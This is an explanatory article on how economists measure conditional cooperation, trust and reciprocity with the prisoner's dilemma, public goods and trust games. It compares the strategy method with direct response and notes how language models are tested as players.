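# Measuring conditional cooperation, trust and reciprocity in AI agents

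## What are conditional cooperation, trust and reciprocity, and which games measure them?

Conditional cooperation means cooperating more when others cooperate more. For decades, economists and psychologists have studied it, along with trust and reciprocity, by having volunteers play games for money in which each person's earnings depend partly on what someone else does. In these mixed-motive games, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They all earn more if everyone cooperates than if no one does, but each can earn even more, at least in the short term, by holding back while the others cooperate. In the last few years, researchers have run the same games with AI agents, mostly language models.

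Most of this work relies on the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the trust game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used these payoffs with AI models in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*.

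| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A more either way, so A will defect if she cares only about her own points. B faces the same payoffs, and if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating. Neither can do better by switching alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the one-shot game (a game played once).

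A wholly selfish player may cooperate if the game is repeated. Suppose the game stops with probability w after each round, so that it lasts 1/w rounds on average, and B cooperates until A defects once, then defects for good. If A always cooperates, she can expect 3/w points. If she defects from the start, she gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + (1/w − 1). Cooperating therefore earns her at least as many points on average whenever w is one half or less. Cooperating now in order to gain from the other player's later cooperation is called strategic cooperation.

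The incentive to cooperate weakens if both players know which round is the last. In round ten of ten, a player can defect without losing anything in later rounds. A player who expects defection in round ten has no reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. As Pal and colleagues point out, defecting in the final round gives the higher payoff whatever a player believes about the other. The earlier steps also require a belief that the other player will reason the same way.

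In a repeated game, an action is a single choice, such as defecting in round four. The history is everything that has happened in the game before a player chooses. A policy, also called a strategy, is a rule that gives a player's choice, or the probability of each choice, for every history. For example, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous action. If a policy depends only on the previous round, five numbers describe it completely: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For tit-for-tat, these are 1 in the first round, 1 after mutual cooperation, 0 after cooperating against a defector, 1 after defecting against a cooperator and 0 after mutual defection.

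Results from one-shot and repeated games should not be pooled. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. In Pal and colleagues' repeated game, four of the five models always cooperated in the first round. Read alone, each paper would give a very different impression of how cooperative language models are, though repetition may not explain the whole difference because the experiments were separate.

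### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group and lets the players choose an amount. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, ran in Zurich, each of four players has 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common project. Player i, who contributes gᵢ, earns

20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four).

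A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a private loss of 0.6. Each of the other three players also gets 0.4, so the group as a whole receives 1.6. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 20. If everyone contributes everything, the contributions total 80 and everyone earns 32. If one player free rides while the other three contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. The loss of 0.6 per token is the same whatever the others do, so a selfish player is predicted to contribute nothing.

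Many people depart from that prediction, and Fischbacher and colleagues examined one possible explanation, that some players are willing to contribute more when others contribute more. A single contribution can't show whether a player is doing this. When all four players decide at the same moment, each can respond only to what she expects the others to do, so a conditional cooperator who expects nothing from her group will contribute nothing, just as a free rider would. For this reason, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, asked players for their beliefs about the others as well as for their contributions.

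Fischbacher and colleagues got around this by asking each player to fill in a schedule, a table of how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. This is called the strategy method because players choose in advance for every case that could arise, whereas in direct response they choose only in the case that has arisen.

The experimenters told participants that they would play only once. With no later rounds, participants could not benefit from building a reputation, so strategic cooperation cannot explain a schedule that rises with the others' contributions. The paper allows that conditional cooperation may be a motivation in its own right or may follow from altruism, the pleasure of giving ("warm glow"), a dislike of unequal outcomes or reciprocity. The term "conditional cooperation" therefore describes a pattern of behavior without specifying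 the motive.

### The trust game

In the trust game, two players move in turn. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced it as the investment game, designed to rule out repeated-game reputation, binding contracts and threats of punishment as explanations of players' behavior. Both players start with $10. The sender passes an amount s to the receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns an amount r between 0 and 3s. The sender ends with 10 − s + r and the receiver with 10 + 3s − r.

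If the sender passes all $10, she has nothing left and the receiver has $40. EconPort (2006), a teaching site for experimental economics, shows that any return from $10 to $30 then leaves both at least as well off as when they started. But a selfish receiver returns nothing, because no later round gives him a reason to. A selfish sender who foresees this passes nothing, and the two leave with $20 between them instead of $40.

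People do not behave like that. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) reports that senders in the 1995 experiment passed $5.16 on average and receivers returned $4.66, so the average sender lost a little. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that if people saw sending purely as an investment under uncertainty, they would keep making bad investments. At least some senders probably have a motive besides expected profit.

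### What trust, reciprocity and altruism mean here

In these experiments, trust means exposing oneself to another's choice because one expects a good enough response. This is narrower than the everyday sense of trust as a feeling or attitude. Under Cox's definition, a sender shows trust if she passes a positive amount and that amount is larger than she would have chosen had she known that nothing would come back. The second condition matters because some people would give money away regardless, and someone making a gift isn't relying on a return.

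Reciprocity is rewarding or punishing someone because of what they chose to do. Altruism is concern for another person's payoff regardless of how that person has behaved. Cox treats altruism and dislike of inequality as kinds of "other-regarding preference", meaning that a person's utility changes when the other's money changes. A reciprocal receiver returns money because the sender chose to send it, whereas an altruistic or inequality-averse receiver would give up the same amount if the two of them had ended up with the same sums by accident.

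Suppose a sender passes $5. She has $5 left and the receiver has $25. Here are four people who might have done it.

- Anna thinks the receiver will probably return about $8, which would leave her with $13. She trusts him.
- Bea expects nothing back. She values a dollar in the receiver's pocket at 40 cents of her own, so each dollar she sends costs her a dollar and is worth $1.20 to her. She stops at $5 because her last few dollars matter more to her than her first few. This is altruism.
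- Carla believes there is one chance in four that the receiver will return the whole $15 and three in four that he will keep it. On average she will finish with $8.75, less than the $10 she could have kept. She likes the gamble.
- Dora is playing ten rounds with the same receiver. She wants to establish a habit of sending and returning from which she will profit, and she plans to send nothing in round ten. Hers is strategic cooperation.

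The experimenter records s = 5 for all of them. A person can also have several of these motives at once, as most people presumably do, and Dora's plan requires some trust too.

The receiver's motives are also unclear. If he returns $10, both finish with $15. He may be repaying a kindness, or he may dislike being $20 richer than someone else, however the gap arose. To separate such motives, Cox added two control games, one in which the receiver cannot return money and one in which the sender has no choice. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design online with American participants, but even with these controls it replicated only the evidence for trust, not the evidence for reciprocity.

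Research on AI agents has often ignored the problem. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had language models act as senders for ten rounds and measured trust by the amount sent, which they describe as standard in the literature. In some runs, they instructed the model to be risk-seeking and paired it with a program that never returned anything. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, finished those games with roughly none of the $100 it could have kept, so it must have sent nearly its whole endowment in every round, even though the prompt included the average amount returned so far. It is surely more natural to attribute this to the instruction to seek risk than to almost complete trust in a receiver that never returned anything.

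### A language model as a player

In these experiments, a language-model agent is a model that receives a game's rules and history as a text prompt and whose reply counts as its move. In their prompt, Pal and colleagues tell the model that there is another agent, that the interaction lasts several rounds, and that each side picks L or R without knowing the other's pick. They list the points for each combination, describe both choices in the previous round and ask for a single letter with no explanation. L stands for cooperation and R for defection. The neutral letters avoid the language textbooks usually use for the game.

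The model carries nothing over between separate calls unless the researcher puts it in the next prompt. Li and colleagues cleared the conversation after each round and supplied the number of rounds remaining and the receiver's average return. A model's "history" in such an experiment is therefore a description. The researcher decides how much to include and can also describe rounds that were never played.

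A language model can reply differently to the same prompt from one call to the next. The model computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or a character) that could come next, and the software then draws one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this draw as a weighted random choice controlled by a setting called temperature. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. If a model gives L a probability of 0.7 and R 0.3 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of L to about 0.84, and at temperature 0 the software should pick L every time.

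Temperature can change the policy that an experimenter measures. At temperature 0, a model that would cooperate seven times in ten looks like one that always cooperates. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a warning by Miller about this. In his true-or-false example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance of the estimate.

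Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical replies in practice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the remaining variation mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token the model picks. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0. One-letter answers probably vary less than longer ones, which have more places to diverge. Temperature has no effect on some models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, quotes DeepSeek's documentation as saying this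 about its reasoning model.

We can estimate how often a model cooperates by asking it the same question many times and counting its answers. Pal and colleagues made 50 calls for each of five situations, with settings meant to give relatively deterministic output, but Meta's llama-3.3-70b still gave mixed answers. After a round in which it had cooperated and the other player had defected, it cooperated in 13 of 50 calls, or 26%. If the calls are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

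### Two questions about any such agent

Watching an agent play is often not enough to recover its conditional policy. Two tit-for-tat players will cooperate in every round, and so will two unconditional cooperators, so their games look identical. The two policies differ in how they respond to a defection, but neither game contains one. Researchers can get the missing information by asking the agent what it would do in every case, provided that its answers match what it does when the case arises in live play, a game played from the first round in which the history comes from the players' own choices.

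Knowing a player's complete policy may not reveal its motive. A receiver that always returns exactly half of what arrives could be acting out of reciprocity, out of concern for the sender's payoff, or on a rule about splitting things in half. For a language model, "motive" can mean what the choice depends on, without implying feelings or wants. The choice might depend on the expected return, the other player's payoff, the fact that the other player made a choice, or the prospect of further rounds. An experimenter can change these one at a time and see whether the model's choice changes.

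## How does asking for a choice in every possible case reveal conditional cooperation?

The strategy method originated in experiments that Reinhard Selten and Heinz Sauermann ran in the late 1950s and early 1960s on oligopoly, a market with only a few competing firms. They could not tell from the moves alone which strategies participants were following, so at first they had participants report how they were planning their choices. Selten then standardized this by having participants draw flow charts with a response to every situation that might come up. In the version he published in 1967, participants played the game repeatedly and then designed a strategy from that experience.

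A complete strategy for a market that runs for many rounds has to specify a great many choices. Fischbacher and colleagues reduced theirs to 21 numbers by playing a single round and letting participants respond only to the rounded average of the other three contributions. As a result, a participant can't treat contributions of 6, 6 and 6 differently from 0, 0 and 18, though she might well want to. Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, suggest letting people respond to the lowest, highest or median contribution instead.

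### The 2001 protocol

The participants were 44 first- and second-semester students in Zurich, none of whom studied economics. They played the public goods game in 11 groups of four, with the payoffs given earlier.

1. Participants read the rules and answered ten control questions. All of them solved all ten.
2. Each participant chose an unconditional contribution, a single number from 0 to 20, without knowing what the others had chosen.
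3. On a new screen, each participant then filled in the table, entering how much she would contribute if the others averaged 0, if they averaged 1, and so on up to 20. There was no time limit.
4. When everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die. Each group member had a number from 1 to 4. The table counted for the member whose number came up, and the unconditional contribution counted for the other three.
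5. The experimenters averaged those three unconditional contributions, rounded the result, and read the fourth member's contribution from the matching row of her table.

Fischbacher and colleagues give an example in which the four unconditional contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens and the die picks the fourth member. The other three contribute an average of 6. Her table lists 5 for that average, so she contributes 5 instead of 10, and the project receives 23 tokens. Each member gets 0.4 × 23 = 9.2 tokens from the project, and the four finish with 25.2, 23.2, 21.2 and 24.2 tokens. Participants in the experiment earned an average of 27.6 Swiss francs, about $21 at the time.

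### Why it pays to answer truthfully

A participant's table has a one in four chance of counting. If it counts, the average contribution of the other three members determines which row applies. They chose their contributions without seeing her table, so she can't influence which row that is. The best she can do is fill in each row as if the others had already contributed that row's average and it were her turn.

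Let p(k) be the probability she gives to the others averaging k, and let u(g, k) be the value to her of contributing g when they do. The table is then worth

¼ × [p(0) u(g₀, 0) + p(1) u(g₁, 1) + … + p(20) u(g₂₀, 20)].

Each entry appears in only one term, so she maximizes the sum by maximizing each term separately. Her beliefs, the p(k), change how much a row matters to her but not which entry is best for it, unless she thinks the row is impossible. If she is certain that the others will never average 20, she loses nothing by answering that row carelessly.

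The incentive is real but small. Someone who overstates every row by one token, perhaps to look generous, loses 0.6 tokens if her table counts, an expected loss of 0.15 tokens. That is probably enough to discourage random answers, but it would do little against a strong wish to make a good impression.

The unconditional contribution is harder to interpret because it depends on beliefs as well as willingness. Fischbacher and colleagues add that even a selfish player might contribute unconditionally if she expected the fourth member's table to rise with the average contribution of the others. With these payoffs, she gains only if the table rises by two or more tokens between neighboring rows. One extra token from her moves the average up by one row at most, and if the fourth member matches that increase exactly, he adds one token and she gets back 0.8 for the 1 she gave.

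### From a schedule to a type

*Using the Strategy Method and Beliefs to Explain Group Size and MPCR* (Gächter and Marino Fages, 2023) includes three made-up schedules for a game in which each player has 10 tokens, so the table has 11 rows instead of 21.

| Others' average | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
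| **Player 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 3** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

We can summarize Player 1's choices with a straight line, where x is the others' average contribution and y is her own. The mean of x is 5 and the mean of y is 43/11, or about 3.91. The least-squares slope is the sum of (x − 5)(y − 3.91) divided by the sum of (x − 5)², which is 72/110, or about 0.65. The intercept is 43/11 − 5 × 72/110, or about 0.64. She adds roughly two thirds of a token for each extra token in the others' average. Exact matching would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and Player 2's line is flat at 0.

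Player 3 closely matches the others' contributions up to 5, then contributes less when they go higher. The same calculation gives him a slope of 0.13 and an intercept of 1.36, which makes him look like someone who contributes a little whatever the others do.

Fischbacher and colleagues classified people by the pattern of their contributions rather than by slope. A free rider enters 0 in every row. A conditional cooperator's schedule either rises without ever falling, or rises with small lapses and has a positive Spearman rank correlation significant at the 1% level. Spearman's correlation compares the order of two lists, and equals 1 if every increase in the others' average comes with an increase in the player's own contribution. Player 1's correlation is 0.99, so she easily qualifies as a conditional cooperator. Player 3's is 0.35, which could easily arise by chance with only 11 rows. He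 is classified as hump-shaped because his contributions rise up to about half the endowment, then decline.

The 44 students divided as follows.

| Type | Participants | Share | Mean unconditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 22 | 50% | 8.4 |
| Free rider | 13 | 30% | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | 14% | 9.0 |
| Other | 3 | 7% | 12.7 |

Of the 44 people, 22 (50%) were conditional cooperators, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave less than the others, and only 11.9% of entries in this group's tables were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues call this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias".

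They used the bias to explain why contributions usually fall when groups play the game repeatedly. If everyone contributes 80% of what the others averaged in the round before, a group that starts at 10 tokens falls to about 1 after ten more rounds, and a few free riders would speed up the decline. This explanation holds only if people's schedules stay the same while contributions collapse. Participants gave almost the same answers as before when they filled in a hypothetical table after the experiment, but they had not experienced a collapse.

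### How much depends on the cut-offs

A rank correlation measures how consistently a schedule rises, not how much. Someone who contributes nothing when the others average 10 tokens or less, and one token when they average more, would have a correlation of 0.87 over the 21 rows. That would classify her as a conditional cooperator, even though she never gives more than one of her 20 tokens. By contrast, one of the Zurich students entered 1 in every row and was classified as "other", because the free-rider rule requires zeros.

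*The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) uses a second scheme alongside the original one. It compares each schedule with five stereotypes: always contributing what earns the player most (zero in this game), contributing half the others' average, matching the average, contributing everything, and contributing half the endowment. It then adds up the differences row by row and assigns the player to the nearest stereotype, which makes both of the people just described "own-maximizers".

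Fallucchi and colleagues applied the two schemes to the same 44 schedules from 2001. Under the original rules, 29.5% of participants are free riders. Under the new rules, 43.2% are own-maximizers, 20.5% are weak conditional cooperators (nearest to half the average) and 27.3% are strong ones (nearest to the full average). Much of the difference comes from the hump-shaped schedules, which have no separate type under the new rules and are assigned to other types. Player 3 would become a weak conditional cooperator. Player 1 would count as a strong one, even though her slope of 0.65 is closer to one half than to 1, because her entries differ from exact matching by 12 tokens in total and from half-matching by 15.5.

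No scheme can avoid this, because people's schedules don't fall into a few natural groups. Fallucchi and colleagues report that 551 participants in six earlier studies submitted 397 different schedules, 381 of which were chosen by just one person each. Only two schedules, giving nothing in every case and exactly matching what others gave, were chosen by more than a handful of people.

In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) collected 17 replications of the Zurich experiment and found that researchers had not always used the same criteria to classify schedules. After they reclassified more than 7,000 schedules under one set of rules, conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern. According to Li and Noussair's summary of that review, the share of conditional cooperators ranged from 40.7% to 77.6% across studies, with a mean of 61.7%. These results suggest that many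 people are conditional cooperators, but an exact percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the classification rule used.

### Separating willingness from beliefs

A schedule shows how much a person would contribute at each level of the others' contributions, but not which level she expects. Researchers can therefore measure her responses and her expectations separately, then combine them to predict what she will contribute. Player 1 will contribute 2 tokens if she thinks the others will average 2, and 6 if she thinks they will average 8.

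Gächter and Marino Fages used this method to study the old finding that people contribute more when each contributed token returns more to the group. Their 936 participants, British and aged 18 to 25, first filled in a table online. They then played the game once more, making a single contribution and guessing the others' average contribution, with a reward for an exactly correct guess. In groups of three, raising the return per member from 0.4 to 0.8 raised the average guess from 4.0 to 4.6 tokens and the average contribution from 4.0 to 5.0. The contributions in the tables stayed mostly the same, and Gächter and Marino Fages conclude that a higher return raises contributions by raising what people expect others to contribute.

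That is probably right in part. But if someone with a slope below 1 raises her expectation by 0.6 tokens, her contribution should rise by less than 0.6 by her schedule, and contributions rose by a whole token. The estimates are imprecise, so the gap may be partly noise. One exception among the schedules was that the average entry rose by about half a token at the higher return for participants who filled in their tables under the 2001 payment rule.

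### Larger groups

Under the 2001 payment rule, only one member's table counts, so the incentive weakens as groups grow. The chance that a given table counts is 25% in a group of four, 11% in a group of nine and 3% in a group of 30. If people in larger groups fill in their tables differently, a researcher can't tell whether they are responding to the group's size or to the weaker incentive.

Gächter and Marino Fages fix the chance at 50% by making a separate random draw for each player. Several tables may then count at once, which is a problem because each player's row depends on what the others contribute. They solve this in two steps. Suppose the three players in the table above make unconditional contributions of 5, 0 and 4, and each token pays 0.4 to every member.

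- First, the experimenter looks up everyone's row using the unconditional contributions. The others average 2 for Player 1, so her table gives 2. Player 2's gives 0. Player 3 faces an average of 2.5, which rounds up to 3, and his table gives 2.
- Then comes the draw. If it picks Player 1's unconditional contribution, she gives 5 and the experimenter uses the looked-up contributions of the other two, 0 and 2. She ends with 10 − 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.8. If it picks her table, she gives 2 and the experimenter uses the others' unconditional contributions, 0 and 4. She ends with 10 − 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 10.4.

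The new procedure is somewhat artificial, since members of one group can receive payments based on projects of different sizes, but its benefits seem to outweigh this drawback. In groups of nine, models based on tables from the new procedure predicted people's later contributions with a mean squared error of 4.3, against 6.7 for the original procedure. In groups of three, where the original rule already gives each table a one-in-three chance of counting, the errors were nearly the same (5.3 and 5.5). People may take the table more seriously when it is more likely to count, although Gächter and Marino Fages also suggest that a 50% chance may be easier to understand.

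About 81% of the 936 participants were conditional cooperators, 6% were hump-shaped contributors and 5% were free riders, and these proportions were similar in groups of three and nine. The figures are far from the Zurich ones, but the participants, setting and classification rules all differed.

A second experiment, with 600 people, compared groups of three and 30. A return of 0.4 per member in a group of 30 would turn one token into 12, so Gächter and Marino Fages held the total return constant across group sizes and lowered the return per member to 0.04 or 0.08 in the larger groups. At the lower total return, the average table entry was 0.45 tokens smaller in groups of 30 than in groups of three, and at the higher one there was hardly any difference. The table entries changed strikingly little, given that at the lower return a contributor lost 0.6 of each token contributed in a group of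 three and 0.96 in a group of 30.

Li and Noussair had 66 students in Arizona each play in groups of two, four and eight, with a return of 0.7 per member at every size. Three student coders classified the schedules by eye from graphs. They judged 45% of the students to be conditional cooperators in pairs and 48% in each of the larger groups, and 44 of the 66 kept the same type at all three sizes. Among those who were conditional cooperators at every size, the average slope was 0.76 in pairs, 0.78 in groups of four and 0.80 in groups of eight.

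Unconditional contributions did rise with group size, from 4.9 tokens in pairs to 6.8 in groups of four and 7.2 in groups of eight. Since students' schedules were nearly the same in each size, Li and Noussair infer that students expected less of a single partner than of a larger group, though they didn't ask students what they expected. They also kept the 2001 payment rule, under which a student's schedule counted half the time in pairs but only one time in eight in the largest groups. This weaker incentive could have hidden or cancelled out a real effect of group size. That is less of a worry because Gächter and Marino Fages found similar schedules across group sizes with the incentive held constant.

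### Why the game has to be played once

Suppose instead that the players expect several more rounds, and that each of the other three contributes 80% of what their fellow members averaged in the previous round. A selfish player contributes one token more than usual in one round, at a cost of 0.6. In the next round, each of the others has seen an average that is a third of a token higher, so together they contribute 0.8 more, of which she gets 0.32. They then respond to each other's increases, and she gets another 0.17, 0.09 and 0.05 in the following three rounds. Over the four rounds she gets back 0.63, slightly more than the extra token cost her.

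If enough rounds remain, a player could enter positive contributions in her table purely out of self-interest. She could also enter contributions that rise with those of the others, if she takes their high contributions as a sign that they will respond to hers. The table would still describe her policy correctly, but it would no longer show whether she is cooperating strategically or is willing to cooperate at a cost to herself.

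A researcher can run several games with the same people and still rule out strategic cooperation by withholding all results until the end, as Li and Noussair did. They also shuffled the groups for each game. Feedback could change the schedules. Li and Noussair cite work by Andreozzi and colleagues (2020) in which conditional cooperators became rarer and free riders more common as people repeated the game.

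People can still bring habits to a game they play only once. Most interactions in life are repeated, and "do what the others do" is a useful rule in them. A student might fill in the diagonal of the table out of habit, or because she has misunderstood the payoffs.

### What conditional cooperators do when matching hurts the group

Fallucchi and colleagues tested this by changing the incentives. At the University of East Anglia, 148 participants filled in tables for four games, with no feedback between games. One was the standard game. In the other three, a player who cares only about money should contribute something, because each additional token she keeps is worth less to her than the one before.

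In the simplest of these, the first token a player keeps is worth £1.15 and each further one 6p less. Each contributed token pays 40p to everyone, as in the standard game. The 13th kept token is worth 43p and the 14th only 37p, so a selfish player keeps 13 and contributes 7, whatever the others do. If the others contribute 3 on average, a player who matches them earns 48p less than if she had contributed 7, and each of the others earns £1.60 less. If they contribute 12 on average, matching them costs her 75p compared with contributing 7, and gives each of the others £2 more.

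Someone who matches out of habit or confusion should match in both cases, but most of the strong conditional cooperators did not. Their typical schedule stayed at 7 until the others' average passed 7, then rose almost one for one with it. In another game, where the selfish contribution falls from 9 to 2 as the others give more, the typical schedule fell and then rose. Only four of the 148 participants systematically made choices that hurt both themselves and the group in all three new games.

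This makes it hard to dismiss their matching as a failure to understand the payoffs. It also narrows the possible motives. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that, in the standard game, theories of altruism and warm glow predict the same contribution however much the others give. A rising schedule therefore already counts against them as complete explanations. To explain behavior in the new games, warm glow would have to begin just as the others' average passed 7. Dislike of unequal outcomes can produce matching, but only in a player who minds being £1 ahead of the others about as much as losing £2, and it doesn't produce the flat stretch below 7.

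Fallucchi and colleagues prefer a model in which people dislike contributing less than the others' average. The model subtracts a penalty from a person's utility equal to ρ times the square of the shortfall, where ρ measures how much the person minds. Giving more than the average carries no penalty. In the standard game, the last token needed to match the average costs 0.6, so anyone with a ρ a little above 0.6 matches exactly. In the new games, the same person contributes whatever earns her most until the average exceeds that amount, then follows the average. The model fits the strong conditional cooperators well, though Fallucchi and colleagues chose it after comparing it with the alternatives on the same data.

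Fallucchi and colleagues also noticed that in three earlier experiments, including the one in Zurich, 22% of free riders (people who entered 0 in every row of the table) had just made a positive unconditional contribution. In the new experiment, where the screen showed what each token would earn in either place, only 2 out of 33 free riders had done this. They suggest that going through the table case by case leads selfish people to realize that contributing zero always earns the most, after they have already made their unconditional choice. If so, filling in the table influences these people's choices as well as recording them.

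## Do people choose the same way when asked in advance as when they respond live?

If filling in a table changes what some people choose, experimenters can instead use direct response, where a player reacts to what another person has actually done. But they then don't learn how players would respond to histories that never occur.

*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011), a survey of experiments that compared the two, gives an example of how many answers direct response can miss. In a game that Charness and Rabin ran, the first mover could end the game with 550 points for each player or let the second mover choose between two other outcomes. Only five of 66 first movers let the second mover choose. Charness and Rabin had asked all 66 second movers in advance, so they had 66 answers instead of the five they would have had with direct response.

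In a repeated game, a player's own choices also affect which histories she sees. Kawamura and Tse (2021), in *Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction*, had 172 people in Japan play a repeated public goods game in groups of four, where each player chose whether to cooperate. A round can end in eight ways from a player's point of view: she cooperated or didn't, and zero, one, two or three of the others cooperated. In a group where everyone always cooperates, she sees only one of the eight, however long the game lasts. For the games with direct response, Kawamura and Tse had to estimate people's strategies statistically. In later games, they asked each player nine questions at the start, covering whether she would cooperate in the first round and after each of the eight outcomes. A computer then played the game using the answers.

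### Types inferred from play

Many researchers have data only from live play, and they classify people by what they contributed. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran ten rounds of a public goods game with 2,591 villagers in 134 Honduran villages. The villagers played in fixed, anonymous groups of five and did not know how many rounds they would play. In each round, each villager had 12 lempiras to keep or contribute. The experimenters doubled the contributions and split them equally, so each lempira contributed paid 0.4 lempiras to every member, the same return as in the 2001 Zurich experiment.

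| | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| High contributors (6 lempiras or more) | 1,527 | 1,250 |
| Low contributors (less than 6) | 1,064 | 1,341 |
| Free riders (0, also counted as low) | 165 | 224 |

By this count, 6% of the villagers were free riders in round 1 and 9% in round 10, against 30% of the students in Zurich. These figures don't show that the villagers were less selfish, because the two studies defined free riders differently. A Zurich free rider entered zero in all 21 rows of a table, whereas a villager counts as a free rider in any round in which she gives nothing. A villager's category also depends on her group. If she always matches the group average, she is a high contributor when that average is 9 lempiras and a low contributor when it is 3, even though her schedule is the same. A selfish villager might also give 6 lempiras in the early rounds as strategic cooperation,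 which the one-shot Zurich game ruled out.

Contributions in Honduras separated into a low and a high cluster after round three and rarely converged afterwards, so a villager in a low-contributing group had few chances to show what she would do in a high-contributing one. Papamichalis and colleagues found that an extra lempira in the others' average contribution raised a player's own contribution in the next round by about one lempira. This average effect would be the same if half the villagers responded by two lempiras and the other half not at all, so we can't use it to work out what share of them were conditional cooperators.

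### Why an answer given in advance might differ

Standard game theory predicts the same choices under both methods, but there are psychological reasons to doubt this. Someone who has just lost money to a cheat is angry, while someone imagining the same event may be calm, which is why experimenters call direct response "hot" and the strategy method "cold". A table of cases may also suggest to people that their answers should vary or form a tidy pattern. Brandts and Charness describe some evidence of tidiness from a bargaining experiment by Rapoport and Fuller, in which the bids people listed in advance rose more consistently with the value of the item than the bids they made live.

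Chen and Roel (2019) suggest two further mechanisms in *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, a plan they registered before running an experiment. First, people may have trouble keeping the cases separate. A second mover who expects the first mover to defect may carry some of her resentment into her answer for the case where he cooperates. Second, people may use unlikely cases to show themselves or others what sort of person they are.

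Such displays cost little under the payment rule. Suppose a selfish participant in the Zurich game thinks there is a 5% chance that the others will average 20 tokens. Her table counts one time in four, so the row for an average of 20 has a 1.25% chance (0.25 × 0.05) of deciding her contribution. Entering 10 in that row instead of 0 costs her 0.075 tokens on average. Giving 10 tokens when she actually faced three full contributors would cost her 6.

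These mechanisms don't all shift choices in the same direction. Anger should make people harsher when they respond live. When people fill in the table in advance, they can display their values at little monetary cost, which should make them more generous to cooperators and perhaps harsher to defectors too.

### Cooperation

In most experiments on cooperation, people have responded much the same on average whether asked in advance or live. Brandts and Charness ran one of the first direct tests in 2000, using the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, a similar game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Second movers either responded after seeing the first mover's choice or said in advance how they would respond to each possible choice. Their responses did not differ significantly in any of the three comparisons (p = 0.57, 0.26 and 0.77). However, everyone played both roles.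 Brosig and colleagues, who did find a difference in their own experiment, suggest that this makes people more reflective and so less emotional in their reactions.

Experiments with public goods games suggest that a person's schedule helps predict what she contributes in play. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II with Appendix*, a critical working paper, cites Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) for the behavioral validity that users of the strategy method tend to rely on. Brandts and Charness summarize an earlier experiment by Fischbacher and Gächter in which people played ten rounds with each method, in varying order. Mean contributions were almost identical, and most people's choices under the two methods were within two tokens of each other in at least seven of the ten rounds. Gächter and Marino Fages found that schedules combined with beliefs predicted contributions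 in every condition they tried, though only with moderate precision for individuals. In groups of nine, the typical error was about 2.1 tokens out of 10 with their new payment rule and 2.6 with the old one.

Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested a more complicated case. Their 85 participants in Lancaster played in groups of five, moving one after another. Each player learned how many of the two players immediately before her had cooperated, but players in the last three positions did not know which position they were in. Everyone played ten rounds with the strategy method, did an unrelated counting task, then played ten rounds with direct response. Anwar and colleagues looked up what the earlier answers implied for the histories that arose in the later rounds. The answers implied cooperation in 367 of 850 cases (43.2%), and people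 actually cooperated in 390 (45.9%). The difference is not significant (p = 0.2362).

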